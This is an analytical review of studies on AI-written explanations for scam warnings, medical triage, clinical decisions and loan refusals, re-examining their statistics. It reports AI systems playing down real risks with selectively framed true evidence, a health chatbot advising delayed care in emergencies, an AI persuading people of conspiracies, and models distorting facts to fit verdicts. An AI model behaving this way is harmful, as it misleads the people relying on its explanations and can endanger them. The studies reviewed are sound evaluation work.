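These results may differ partly because the warnings were designed differently. The workplace warnings sat above the email, where a busy employee could easily skip the details. The warnings in Greco and colleagues' experiment interrupted people and required them to choose, which gave them a reason to read. Katsarakes's participants only had to classify messages, so even a bare recommendation would have had their full attention. An explanation might add most when people are about to act without thinking about risk at all, but none of these experiments varied both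 attention and explanation.

### When the warning is mistaken

A study of a tool called APOLLO (Desolda, Greco and Viganò, 2024) gave an early hint that explanations could help people reject mistaken warnings. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to write explanations for four emails, three of them phishing and one a genuine message from Facebook. The tool correctly recognised the Facebook email as genuine, so the researchers made it write a warning anyway. The warning said that a link labelled "protect your account" led to a different, suspicious website. This mismatch was real but harmless, so the explanation cited accurate evidence from the email that gave poor support for its conclusion.

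Twenty people saw all four emails with their warnings. The mistaken warning received the lowest average trust, 3.8 out of 5, against 4.05 to 4.25 for the others. Asked what the warning was meant to make them do, 62 per cent of participants chose "not continue" for the mistaken warning and 76 per cent for each of the correct ones. Desolda and colleagues took these results as a sign that the explanation had helped people see that the warning might be wrong.

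The evidence for this is weak. The four warnings did not differ significantly, and the gap between 62 and 76 per cent is about three people. Each warning also cited a different cue, so people might have found a mismatched link less alarming than, say, a link made of numbers, whether or not the warning was right. The question about action tested whether people understood what they were supposed to do, not whether they would do it.

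The study measured perceived risk on a scale that ran from "very low risk" through "low risk", "no risk" and "risky" to "very high risk". This order puts "no risk" above "low risk", which makes the ratings less reliable. They averaged 4.0 for the mistaken warning and between 4.1 and 4.2 for the others. People did not rate the explained warnings significantly riskier than participants in an earlier study had rated the standard Chrome, Firefox and Edge warnings, which gave no explanation.

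Cau and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the APOLLO study, then measured clicks in a much larger experiment. Its 750 participants thought they were testing a new email program. They worked through an inbox of fourteen emails, two of them phishing. Clicking a link in either phishing email, or in one of the genuine emails, opened a warning, and people could then go back or continue to the site.

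Some warnings contained hand-written explanations, and others contained explanations by the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 70B. The models wrote in two styles. One named a suspicious feature, such as a link to a bare numerical address, and the other described what would have made the email safe. The table combines the results for the two models. Its last column estimates how well people told correct warnings from the mistaken one, counting a heeded correct warning as a hit and heeding the mistaken one as a false alarm.

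| Style of explanation | Clicked past correct warnings | Clicked past the mistaken warning | Sensitivity to mistakes (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a suspicious feature | 11.0% | 14.1% | 0.15 |
| Says what would have made the email safe | 12.0% | 10.0% | −0.11 |

Both sensitivities are close to zero. People heeded nearly nine in ten warnings of either kind, and the explanations did not noticeably help them identify the bad one. The effect suggested by the APOLLO study did not appear in people's behaviour.

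People obeyed the mistaken warning more often with the second style, though the difference was not statistically significant. Cau and colleagues count obeying a mistaken warning as the worse outcome in their methods section, but in their abstract they credit the second style with reducing false positives. The experiment had only one mistaken warning, so another email might have given a different result. Participants also lost nothing by going back, whereas someone who obeys a mistaken warning in their own inbox might miss a bill or a delivery.

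The share of people who clicked past correct warnings did not differ significantly between either model's explanations and hand-written ones. It was 7.5 per cent with Claude's feature-based explanations and 14.6 per cent with Llama's, a difference that fell just short of significance. Participants had rated Llama's explanations as easier to understand than the hand-written ones, but this evidently did not make them more protective.

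### Suspicion during a scam call

*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed 98 people through a simulated phone call in which a man posing as a prosecutor accused them of involvement in a crime. Participants knew that the caller might be genuine or a scammer, and they rated their suspicion at five stages. One group had no help, another received a single alert at the fourth stage, when the caller asked for financial information, and throughout the call a third saw a language model's predictions of what the caller would say next. If the caller then says roughly what the model predicted, that is some evidence that he is following a script.

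At the fourth stage, average suspicion was 5.23 without help, 6.00 with the single alert and 6.27 with the predictions. At the last stage, when the caller announced a summons, it was 4.43 without help, 5.63 with the alert and 5.73 with the predictions. The three groups differed significantly at both stages. Over the whole call, however, suspicion with the single alert did not differ significantly from suspicion without help. Kim and colleagues conclude that running predictions create stronger and more lasting suspicion than a single alert.

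The late-stage averages give little support to that comparison. With about 33 people in each group, the differences between the predictions and the single alert were 0.27 points at the fourth stage and 0.10 at the fifth, smaller than their standard errors of roughly 0.4 and 0.5. The difference in favor of the predictions was larger at the second and third stages, before the other group had received its alert, but it was not statistically significant then. Any advantage may therefore come from warning people earlier and more often, not from the content of the predictions.

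Everyone in the experiment heard a scam call, so the results also don't show whether the predictions improved people's judgement or only made them more suspicious. The same predictions might make people hang up on a real prosecutor. To find out, the researchers would need to play some participants a genuine call, which they did include when they trained and tested the model.

### Doctors' drug doses

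*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of an AI's recommendation from that of its explanation. In the experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors treated simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They chose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for each patient. Sometimes they saw only the patient's data. At other times they also saw the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's recommended doses with an explanation.

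The AI's recommendation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed for the same patients without help. When the recommendation came with an explanation, the average shift was 85 ml an hour. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. The AI thus clearly influenced prescriptions, but the explanation did not increase its influence.

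Doctors also rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5 on average, and those ratings did not predict how closely a doctor followed the explained recommendations. A hospital choosing between AI systems would therefore learn little about which explanations affect treatment by asking doctors which ones they found useful.

The kind of explanation may be partly responsible. The AI first sorted patients into 750 groups with similar measurements, then recommended doses for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements that best matched the patient to the group. These are case cues, but they explain why the patient was placed in the group, not why people in that group should receive a certain dose. Several doctors said the listed measurements made no physiological sense to them. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the recommendation alone might already have persuaded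 everyone open to persuasion.

An average shift can hide changes in judgement. If the explanation had led doctors to follow good recommendations more and bad ones less, the two effects could have cancelled out. The researchers could not detect this, because doctors do not agree on the right doses for sepsis and there were no correct answers to score against.

None of the doctors saw medical literature cited for a particular dose. When asked afterwards what kind of evidence would matter for their use of such a system, they rated randomised trials 3.3 out of 5 and observational studies 3.0. They modestly preferred stronger evidence about the system as a whole, but their ratings of the explanations had not predicted their behaviour well.

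### Diagnoses from medical images

Diagnosis often has a correct answer, so experiments on medical images can test whether explanations improve decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI that came with explanations. Most used heatmaps or similar displays, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's prediction. A heatmap shows the clinician a cue in the image, but the clinician still has to work out what the cue means.

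The review counted how many studies found a positive effect on each outcome, among those that measured it explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies with a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The results are most favorable for outcomes that rest largely on clinicians' opinions, and least favorable on whether explanations protect patients from the AI's mistakes. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies at low risk of bias, and 33 involved ten or fewer clinicians.

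Even the 68 per cent for diagnostic decisions probably overstates the benefit of explanations, because some of the positive results include the effect of the AI's verdict. One of the review's main examples is an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with the prediction and a heatmap. The review lists the full 6-point rise as a benefit of explained AI, but 5.2 of those points came before the surgeons had seen any explanation. The further 0.8-point rise with the heatmap was not statistically significant, and it could also have come from looking at the scan again, since the surgeons went through the conditions in order. When the heatmap led surgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31 per cent of the time.

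Heatmaps did no better in other well-conducted studies in the review. In one, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the AI's explanations became more detailed. In another, 45 emergency doctors received AI predictions with heatmaps while treating real patients with suspected COVID-19 and did not change their diagnoses, so the AI's verdict can fail to influence people too.

Heatmaps also seem to do little to reduce overreliance. In one study, ten clinicians followed the AI 86 per cent of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included cases that it got wrong. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a larger experiment, which they left out of their main analysis because people had designed its explanations by hand. Across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions.

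Explanations that made clinicians compare possibilities had better results. In one study, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. In another, ten clinicians who saw evidence for and against a diagnosis were more accurate than when they saw a single prediction, and their trust matched the AI's reliability more closely. A heatmap or a list of suspicious features shows only evidence for the AI's verdict, so it can easily make people more willing to accept that verdict whether or not it is right. Evidence on both sides gives them a reason to reject the verdict when the case for it is weak. Both studies were small, though, so their results are promising but preliminary.

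## Can an explanation cite the right evidence and still play down the risk?

Language models can write explanations that cite the right evidence and still play down the risk. They do this on request, and ChatGPT Health, a consumer health chatbot, has done it without being asked. How far such explanations mislead people is less clear. In An and colleagues' experiment, readers rated explanations that played down the risk as much less helpful than warnings, but not clearly less grounded in evidence. The researchers call this a grounding illusion. The ratings fit a simpler account about as well, which is that readers correctly noticed that the explanations mentioned the warning signs, but disliked how those signs were interpreted.

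### Ways to soften a warning

An and colleagues built VEXA, a testbed that varies an explanation's evidence and interpretation separately. They use the same scam detector throughout, and the same method for extracting the words that most influenced its decision. They either give these words to the language model that writes the explanation or withhold them, and they instruct it either to keep the warning or to weaken it. In some versions, the model also adopts a supportive or analytical style. Without the extracted words, it can still mention details of the message, but it has to choose them itself.

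In an earlier paper on VEXA, An and colleagues found that supplying the cues raised an automatic score for the explanations' correctness from 0.37 to 0.59. The newer experiment keeps the cues and tests the effect of changing the interpretation.

VEXA softens warnings in four ways. The examples in the table are invented. They concern a text message saying that a parcel is on hold until the recipient pays a £1.99 fee through a shortened link within 24 hours.

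| Kind of softening | What the explanation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign reinterpretation | Gives the cue an innocent meaning | The fee probably covers customs charges. |
| Added uncertainty | Treats the cue as inconclusive | A shortened link does not prove that the sender is a criminal. |
| Normalising | Presents the cue as ordinary | Delivery firms often set short deadlines. |
| Reframing | Turns from the danger to another subject | The deadline is a useful reminder to arrange delivery. |

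Every example has surface citation because it mentions a real detail of the message. Some are also reasonable, because a shortened link does not prove anything.

An explanation can even assess every cue correctly and still understate the risk, if it doesn't consider the cues together. Suppose that one in ten messages like this is a scam, and that a fee, a short deadline and a shortened link are each three times as common in scams as in harmless messages. Any one of them alone raises the chance of a scam from 10 to only 25 per cent. If the three are independent, together they multiply the odds by 27, from 1:9 to 3:1, which raises the chance to 75 per cent. An explanation that assesses each cue separately can truthfully call each one inconclusive and still leave the reader thinking that the message is probably safe.

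People have long misled one another with true statements. *JANUS* (2026), which studies how language models distort facts in pursuit of a goal, draws on research into framing, in which a speaker selects and emphasises parts of the truth, and paltering, the strategic use of true statements to create a false impression. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (2026) uses the term "evidence distortion" for claims that cite real statistics or sources but reach a conclusion the evidence does not warrant. This category emphasises conclusions that are broader or stronger than the evidence allows. An explanation that plays down a risk usually errs the other way, by concluding less than the evidence supports, which can be mistaken for caution.

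### How readers rated the explanations

In the human study, 28 people each gave nine sets of ratings, 252 in total, to explanations of 18 scam messages. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, perceived groundedness, appropriateness and reasoning support. None of these ratings measured the message's risk.

Among explanations that cited the detector's cues, playing down the risk significantly lowered both helpfulness (by 1.41 points) and appropriateness (by 1.08). Perceived groundedness fell by 0.39 points, which was not significant (the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.94 to a rise of 0.16).

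To express the contrast as one number, An and colleagues subtract the mean of three other ratings from perceived groundedness and call the result the grounding-illusion gap:

$$\text{gap} = G - \frac{H + A + R}{3}$$

Here G is perceived groundedness, H helpfulness, A appropriateness and R reasoning support. For risk-diluting explanations with cues, the gap is 3.66 − (3.00 + 3.22 + 3.14)/3, or 0.54. The table gives the gap for every condition in the human study. Its figures differ slightly from the falls above because it averages over all ratings, while the falls compare each participant's own averages.

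| Explanation | Perceived groundedness | Mean of the other three | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, with cues | 3.89 | 4.11 | −0.22 |
| Risk-diluting, with cues | 3.66 | 3.12 | 0.54 |
| Warning, without cues | 3.96 | 4.13 | −0.17 |
| Risk-diluting, without cues | 3.03 | 2.97 | 0.06 |
| Warning, with cues and adapted style | 3.74 | 4.17 | −0.43 |
| Risk-diluting, with cues and adapted style | 3.22 | 2.93 | 0.29 |

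Dilution widened the gap between groundedness and the other three ratings by 0.76 points when the explanation cited the cues and by about 0.22 when it did not. The other three ratings fell by roughly a point either way, but groundedness fell by only 0.23 points with the cues, compared with 0.93 without them. Citing the cues therefore seems to have limited the drop in groundedness.

The explanations with an adapted style make it less certain that citing cues improves groundedness. They also cited the cues, but the risk-diluting ones averaged only 3.22 for groundedness, compared with 3.66 for plain explanations with cues and 3.03 for explanations without them. Either the risk-diluting style undid most of the benefit of citing cues, or the 3.66 is partly due to chance.

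An illusion would do most harm if citing the detector's cues made the reassurance itself more convincing, but readers' ratings show little sign of that. Adding the cues to risk-diluting explanations raised appropriateness from 3.16 to 3.22 and reasoning support from 3.08 to 3.14. Helpfulness rose somewhat more, from 2.68 to 3.00.

### A high groundedness score may be accurate

The groundedness question was only about whether the explanation mentioned specific cues. A careful reader should therefore give a risk-diluting explanation with cues a high score for groundedness, but low scores for helpfulness and reasoning support because it misinterprets those cues.

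This makes the gap hard to interpret as a measure of illusion. A reader who sees through the explanation completely might score it 5 for groundedness and 1 on the other three scales, which gives the largest possible gap, 4. A reader who is completely fooled might score it 5 on everything, which gives a gap of zero. The gap is therefore widest for the readers who are least fooled. An illusion should appear as high scores for helpfulness, appropriateness and reasoning support, but those scores fell by about a point.

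To learn whether readers can detect dilution, researchers would have to ask them whether the evidence justifies the explanation's conclusion. The choice of question also matters when language models are the judges. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), language models approved nearly all explanations of denied requests when asked whether the stated reasons were correct, but distinguished good explanations from bad when asked about the outcome of following the advice.

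Some people may still have been fooled without it showing in the averages. For explanations with cues, the standard deviation of the helpfulness ratings rose from 0.80 for warnings to 1.41 for risk-diluting explanations. The risk-diluting explanations had an average rating of 3.00, and their ratings were as spread out as if every score from 1 to 5 were equally common. Evidently, some readers found these explanations very helpful and others found them useless. Those who found them very helpful may have accepted the reassurance, or they may have been shown an explanation that softened the warning only a little.

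### What the statistics can bear

A non-significant result does not show that nothing changed. Halsey (2025) notes in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that conventional p-values can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, but never for it. Lakens (2017) describes a method in *Equivalence Tests* that reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter to them, then test whether the data rule out effects at least that large.

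The groundedness result would fail such a test at any demanding standard. If half a point is the smallest fall that matters, the usual form of the test requires the whole 90 per cent confidence interval to lie within half a point of zero. The interval calculated from the published figures runs from a fall of about 0.85 to a rise of about 0.07. The data are therefore consistent with a fall in groundedness more than half as large as the fall in helpfulness.

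The sample was small for detecting a fall of 0.39 points. The published intervals and effect sizes imply that only about 22 of the 28 participants rated both kinds of explanation with cues, whereas a study would need roughly 80 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true fall of that size. An and colleagues corrected their p-values for making several comparisons, which guards against false discoveries but makes a real fall easier to miss. The corrected p-value for groundedness was 0.64, and without the correction it would have been about 0.16.

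A significant fall in helpfulness and a non-significant fall in groundedness do not by themselves show that the two falls differ. Helpfulness fell by 1.02 points more than groundedness. If the two changes were unrelated from person to person, the 95 per cent interval for that difference would run from about 0.1 to 1.9. The interval would be narrower if, as seems likely, people who marked an explanation down on one scale tended to mark it down on the other. So dilution probably lowered helpfulness ratings more than groundedness ratings. The same calculation for appropriateness gives a difference of 0.69 points, with an interval that just includes zero.

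In the firmest result, readers rated risk-diluting explanations that cited cues 0.50 points higher for groundedness than for reasoning support, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.71. Readers therefore distinguished between mentioning evidence and reasoning well from it. They were not simply in the habit of scoring groundedness higher, because the two ratings were almost equal for warnings with cues and for risk-diluting explanations without them.

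Some of the difference between the warnings and the risk-diluting explanations may also come from the messages they explained. The researchers used 18 messages, but their automated evaluation covered nine explanations in each condition, which suggests that the warnings were about one set of nine messages and the risk-diluting explanations about another. If so, the risk-diluting set may, for instance, have contained more conspicuous cues, which would have kept groundedness high. This would not affect comparisons among the risk-diluting explanations, such as the 0.63-point gain in groundedness from adding the cues, provided that those conditions shared the same nine messages.

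### Why the automated judges had larger gaps

An and colleagues also had two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, score the explanations on the same five scales. The table shows the LLM judges' scores for risk-diluting explanations beside the human readers' scores.

| Rater | Cues | Perceived groundedness | Mean of the other three | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | With | 3.66 | 3.12 | 0.54 |
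| GPT-5.4 | With | 3.44 | 1.52 | 1.92 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | With | 4.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| People | Without | 3.03 | 2.97 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | Without | 4.89 | 4.15 | 0.74 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Without | 5.00 | 4.33 | 0.67 |

For explanations with cues, the judges' gaps were three to six times as large as people's. An and colleagues interpret this as a stronger grounding illusion and warn that automated evaluators may overestimate how trustworthy such explanations are. The scores for these explanations suggest the opposite. GPT-5.4 gave all nine the minimum score for helpfulness. The judges had large gaps because they recognised the cues but firmly rejected the interpretation.

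Gemini's scores were more extreme than its averages suggest. Its helpfulness scores averaged 1.50 with a standard deviation of 1.41. If they were whole numbers, they must have been seven 1s and a single 5, which makes eight scores, although the paper reports nine. Appropriateness and reasoning support have the same average and standard deviation. On each of these three scales, Gemini therefore gave nearly every explanation a 1 and one explanation a 5, which raised the average by half a point.

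The judges' scores for the explanations without cues are more puzzling. They averaged above 4, although the writer of these explanations had instructions to play down the risk and people rated them the least helpful of any condition. A developer who relied on the judges to choose among the softened explanations would have chosen the ones that people found least helpful.

One possible reason is that the softening partly failed. Without a list of cues to reinterpret, the writer may have described the dangers of an obvious scam and then hedged. The ratings fit this, since both judges gave these explanations their lowest clarity scores (3.22 from GPT-5.4 and 1.67 from Gemini) and high scores for reasoning support. But if much of the warning had survived, people should have found the explanations useful, and they did not.

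The judges may instead detect dilution mainly when an explanation puts a harmless interpretation next to a suspicious phrase. General reassurance contains no such contradiction, so a judge might rate it as balanced advice. This would be a more serious weakness, because an explanation could avoid a bad score by citing less evidence. A preference for text from a related model is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-5.2 also wrote the explanations with cues, which GPT-5.4 scored harshly, and Gemini showed the same pattern as GPT-5.4. Deciding between the first two accounts would require comparing the explanations themselves.

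An and colleagues acknowledge that their study was small, that it recruited people connected with universities, and that the risk-diluting explanations came from deliberate instructions rather than a system in use. They call for research on security decisions and on whether people's trust matches a system's reliability. These limits do not undermine their central warning that a check for surface citation would pass every risk-diluting explanation that names the cues, and that a survey asking readers only about groundedness might do the same. But the study's ratings do not establish that the cited cues made anyone believe the reassurance.

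### From ratings to conclusions

To find out whether people believe an explanation that plays down a risk, researchers have to ask them to judge the risk. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes an experiment that did this. Security analysts classified emails as malicious or not, and one malicious email impersonating Microsoft 365 came with a rationale taken from a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

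Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Risk Cues*, measured how misleading arguments changed the conclusions of language models, not people. They collected 6,614 YouTube videos, about a third of them scams, and had GPT-5.5 argue for the wrong verdict on each, using only genuine quotations and images from the video. A model first judged a video without help, then again after reading the misleading argument. The misled rate is the share of the model's initially correct verdicts that became wrong.

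Most large models rarely changed a correct verdict. The share of correct verdicts changed, or misled rate, was 0.7 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Pro, 0.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 4.7 per cent for GPT-6.1-sol and 8.4 per cent for the largest Qwen model. GLM-4.1V, a small model with nine billion parameters, had a misled rate of 57.6 per cent, which fell to 10.5 per cent when it also read the opposing argument and both sides' rebuttals. Training a small Qwen model on labelled videos made it more accurate but easier to mislead, raising its accuracy from 82.3 to 92.7 per cent and its misled rate from 8.5 to 12.9 per cent.

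These rates combine errors that exaggerate a risk with errors that play one down. Two-thirds of the test videos were harmless, so most of the misleading arguments exaggerated a risk. In a separate test that comes closer to dilution, Wang and colleagues gave each of the six large models only a defence argument, that the video was harmless. The largest Qwen model then raised fewer false alarms, 4.6 per cent against 8.1 per cent, but by calculation from the published accuracy it also caught only about 70 per cent of the scams, down from 81. Its criterion had shifted towards calling videos safe. None of the other five models became noticeably more likely to call videos safe, and four of them raised slightly more false alarms.

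One test video is titled "Is Bitconnect a scam?". The defence argued that the title and description showed an investigation and a personal update, not a solicitation. But the description invited viewers to join the scheme through the speaker's link, and the video displayed a page promising daily profits. A program confirmed that every citation on both sides matched the video, including those in the defence's misleading argument. GPT-6.1-sol had made the same mistake unprompted, classifying the video as a warning about scams.

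Research on conspiracy theories provides evidence that true statements can mislead people. In an experiment in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued for a conspiracy theory under instructions to make only true claims. Belief in the theory still rose by 8 per cent. This was about a third of the rise in earlier experiments without the restriction, and smaller than the 21 per cent fall when the AI argued against the theory. The paper attributes the remaining effect to selective emphasis and missing context. The experiment shows an effect on belief itself, but the AI was trying to persuade people of a theory. Playing down a warning about someone's own bank account might be more or less effective.

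### Softening that nobody asked for

VEXA's writer softened warnings because it was instructed to. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found similar wording in a product that OpenAI had launched the month before. They wrote 60 medical cases, presented each in 16 versions, and asked ChatGPT Health to choose among four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. They compared the chatbot's recommendations with doctors' judgements, and no patients took part.

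Four of the cases were clear emergencies, two involving asthma and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of its 64 responses to these cases, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. One explanation correctly described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then added that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". The explanation included the warning sign but followed it with uncertainty and a reassuring detail.

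Giving the chatbot more evidence did not reliably help. When the ketoacidosis case described only symptoms, all 16 responses recommended the emergency department. When it also included laboratory results confirming the condition, 5 of 16 responses did not recommend it. One of those explanations called the patient's potassium and creatinine levels reassuring, although normal levels do not make ketoacidosis safe. In a case of suicidal thoughts, a banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses when the case included no test results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal results. Across the four emergency cases, the effect of adding results was not statistically significant, so the ketoacidosis pattern may be partly chance.

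In cases where doctors would accept either of two levels of urgency, the chatbot also changed its recommendation more often when told that family or friends had played down the symptoms. The share of changed recommendations rose from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent. But only about half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the changed recommendations stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable.

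The chatbot reached a mild conclusion itself, and there was no separate detector whose warning its explanations could fail to convey. It explained that conclusion consistently, so its explanations had semantic agreement with a wrong verdict. Calling them risk-diluting requires another standard, such as the one in *RCMN* (2026), a work on misleading public messages. That standard compares the interpretation a message encourages with the one the evidence warrants. Under it, an explanation that rightly played down a detector's false alarm would not count as risk-diluting. But someone has to decide what the evidence warrants, as the doctors did for the triage cases.

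Researchers disagree about how often this problem occurs. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six other leading models on one version of each of the same 60 cases. On the four emergencies, the models chose too low a triage level in 17 per cent of responses to the original prompt, which required a single letter. When the prompt was a patient's message instead, they chose too low a level in 21 per cent of single-letter answers and 50 per cent of answers in ordinary prose. The study did not test ChatGPT Health, but that system's published responses contained one error on the same four versions, compared with 33 errors in 64 responses across all the versions.

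The 50 per cent figure makes the prose answers look more dismissive than they were. Every answer counted as an error had recommended same-day care, which the four-level scale could only record as 24 to 48 hours. In the team's own asthma case, three of five models chose the emergency option in at most a quarter of trials when they had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care every time when they answered in prose.

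Much of the apparent softening in the prose answers was conditional advice. For the four emergencies, 60 per cent of the prose answers made seeking more urgent care conditional on something the patient had to check or report. Advice to go to hospital if breathing gets worse is weaker than advice to go now, and it would be dangerous for someone who misjudges their own breathing. But unlike the reassuring explanation of a scam, it still mentions the danger and describes the signs that should lead the patient to seek more urgent care.

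## How often do AI explanations misstate what their evidence shows?

Language models misstate evidence even when nobody asks them to, but how often depends heavily on the model and on how researchers count the errors. In one test of explanations for decisions such as refused loans, two small models got the direction of about a quarter of the factors wrong, while the best model got fewer than 2 per cent wrong. Two audits of Google's AI summaries, which draw on external sources, found that 11 per cent and about 43 per cent of the statements checked lacked support. These studies all compared text with evidence and did not measure what readers concluded about a risk or whether they trusted the explanation.

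### Checking an explanation against its attribution

When a language model turns a table of feature attributions into prose, researchers can check the prose against the table. A second language model reads the explanation without seeing the table and records each factor's stated rank, direction and value. A program then compares these records with the table. Rank accuracy is the share of factors whose importance rank matches the table. Sign accuracy and value accuracy are the corresponding shares for direction and value.

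In an invented example, a lender's model refuses a loan, and a language model writes this explanation:

> The main reason is that you asked to repay the loan over 48 months. You also have little in savings. Finally, your income of £21,000 counted against you.

The table compares the explanation with the three strongest factors in the attribution.

| Factor | Attribution | Rank (true / stated) | Effect on risk (true / stated) | Value (true / stated) |
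|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment period | +0.12 | 1 / 1 | Raised / raised | 48 months / 48 months |
| Income | −0.08 | 2 / 3 | Lowered / raised | £31,000 / £21,000 |
| Savings | +0.05 | 3 / 2 | Raised / raised | £400 / none |

Sign accuracy is two out of three because the explanation reverses the effect of income. Rank accuracy is one out of three because the explanation swaps two factors, putting both in the wrong place. Value accuracy depends on how researchers treat the missing savings figure. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) excludes missing values, which would give one out of two here. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) counts them as correct, which would give two out of three. Under the second rule, a model could improve its score by leaving out numbers.

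### Errors that favour the verdict

Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five language models on four datasets, on loans in Germany, promotions in Saudi Arabia, remedial classes in Portugal and law school admissions in the United States. For each dataset, they trained a model to predict a bad outcome, such as default, and picked 100 people whose predicted risk was high enough for a refusal or, for the Portuguese students, compulsory extra classes. Each language model then explained each decision to the person affected in up to 250 words, using the three strongest factors. The instructions stated whether each factor raised or lowered the predicted risk.

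| Model | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% |

The checking method is unlikely to explain the large gaps in sign accuracy. The researchers read 100 explanations themselves and found that the second model had recorded 94 of them perfectly, and only one of its six mistakes concerned a sign.

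The small models copied values well but often reversed the direction of a factor's effect. In 86 per cent of these errors across all models, the explanation presented a favourable factor as a reason for the adverse decision. The two small models did this to 51 to 59 per cent of favourable factors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it to 3 per cent. If the 86 per cent figure also holds for the small models alone, about four in ten factors were favourable, and the small models reversed only about 6 per cent of the unfavourable ones.

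These errors make the case for the verdict look stronger than it was. Since the verdict was always that the person was a high risk, the errors overstate the risk, which is the opposite of what a risk-diluting explanation does. Someone refused a loan might be told that three factors counted against them when the attribution showed two against them and one in their favour.

Van den Bulck and colleagues explained only adverse decisions, so their results do not show what happens when a system reaches a favourable one. If models tend to make the evidence fit whatever verdict they are given, they would play down warning signs in a case the system had judged safe. A scam that a detector missed could then come with a reassuring explanation.

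### Why models reverse a factor

Van den Bulck and colleagues read the faulty explanations and found two causes. One was that the language model described factors by their usual associations rather than by what the data showed. Having between one and five years of work experience lowered the predicted risk for every Saudi employee for whom it was a leading factor, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with "stability and commitment". In the German loan data, some values that sound bad, such as having no checking account or a credit history labelled "critical", lowered the predicted risk. GPT-4o mini never described these values correctly.

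Language models sometimes distort the facts to justify the decision they are explaining. For a third of the Portuguese students, all three leading factors lowered the predicted risk of failing, but Ministral 14B and Mistral Large described some of these factors as problems. For instance, they told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts themselves. It told Saudi employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested that this showed a lack of confidence in their current role.

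A student with three favourable factors could still get an adverse decision because the threshold for requiring extra classes was only a 10 per cent predicted chance of failing. The factors could lower the student's risk without bringing it below that threshold. An accurate explanation would have said that the main factors helped the student, but not enough, which is awkward to write when the task is to explain an adverse decision. The researchers chose the thresholds to get enough adverse decisions to study, so such cases may be rarer in systems with higher thresholds.

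Errors triggered by particular values can also affect some groups more than others. Women and younger people in the Saudi data were more likely to have one to five years of experience. GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important factor right for only 37 per cent of women, compared with 70 per cent of men. Gender and age did not themselves cause the errors. When the researchers relabelled young employees as older and changed nothing else, accuracy stayed about the same (34 per cent before and 32 per cent after).

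The two most accurate models were also the most expensive, and Van den Bulck and colleagues worry that poorer institutions will give people less faithful explanations. But the price difference per decision looks small, since a 250-word explanation from the most expensive model would probably cost about a cent or less at the published prices, including the instructions. Privacy is a stronger reason to choose a small model, because a lender can run one on its own computers without sending applicants' details to another company.

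### A loan explanation with three reversed factors

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) examined one explanation closely. Their system predicted a 94 per cent chance of default for a 34-year-old who earned $92,000 a year, rented a home and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. They gave a language model the four strongest factors, each labelled as increasing or decreasing the risk.

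The explanation named four factors as increasing the risk, but the attribution showed that only renting did. Income, age and the purpose of the loan had lowered it, and age was not among the four factors supplied. The explanation also left out the size of the loan, which had the largest effect, at +0.33 compared with +0.12 for the next largest.

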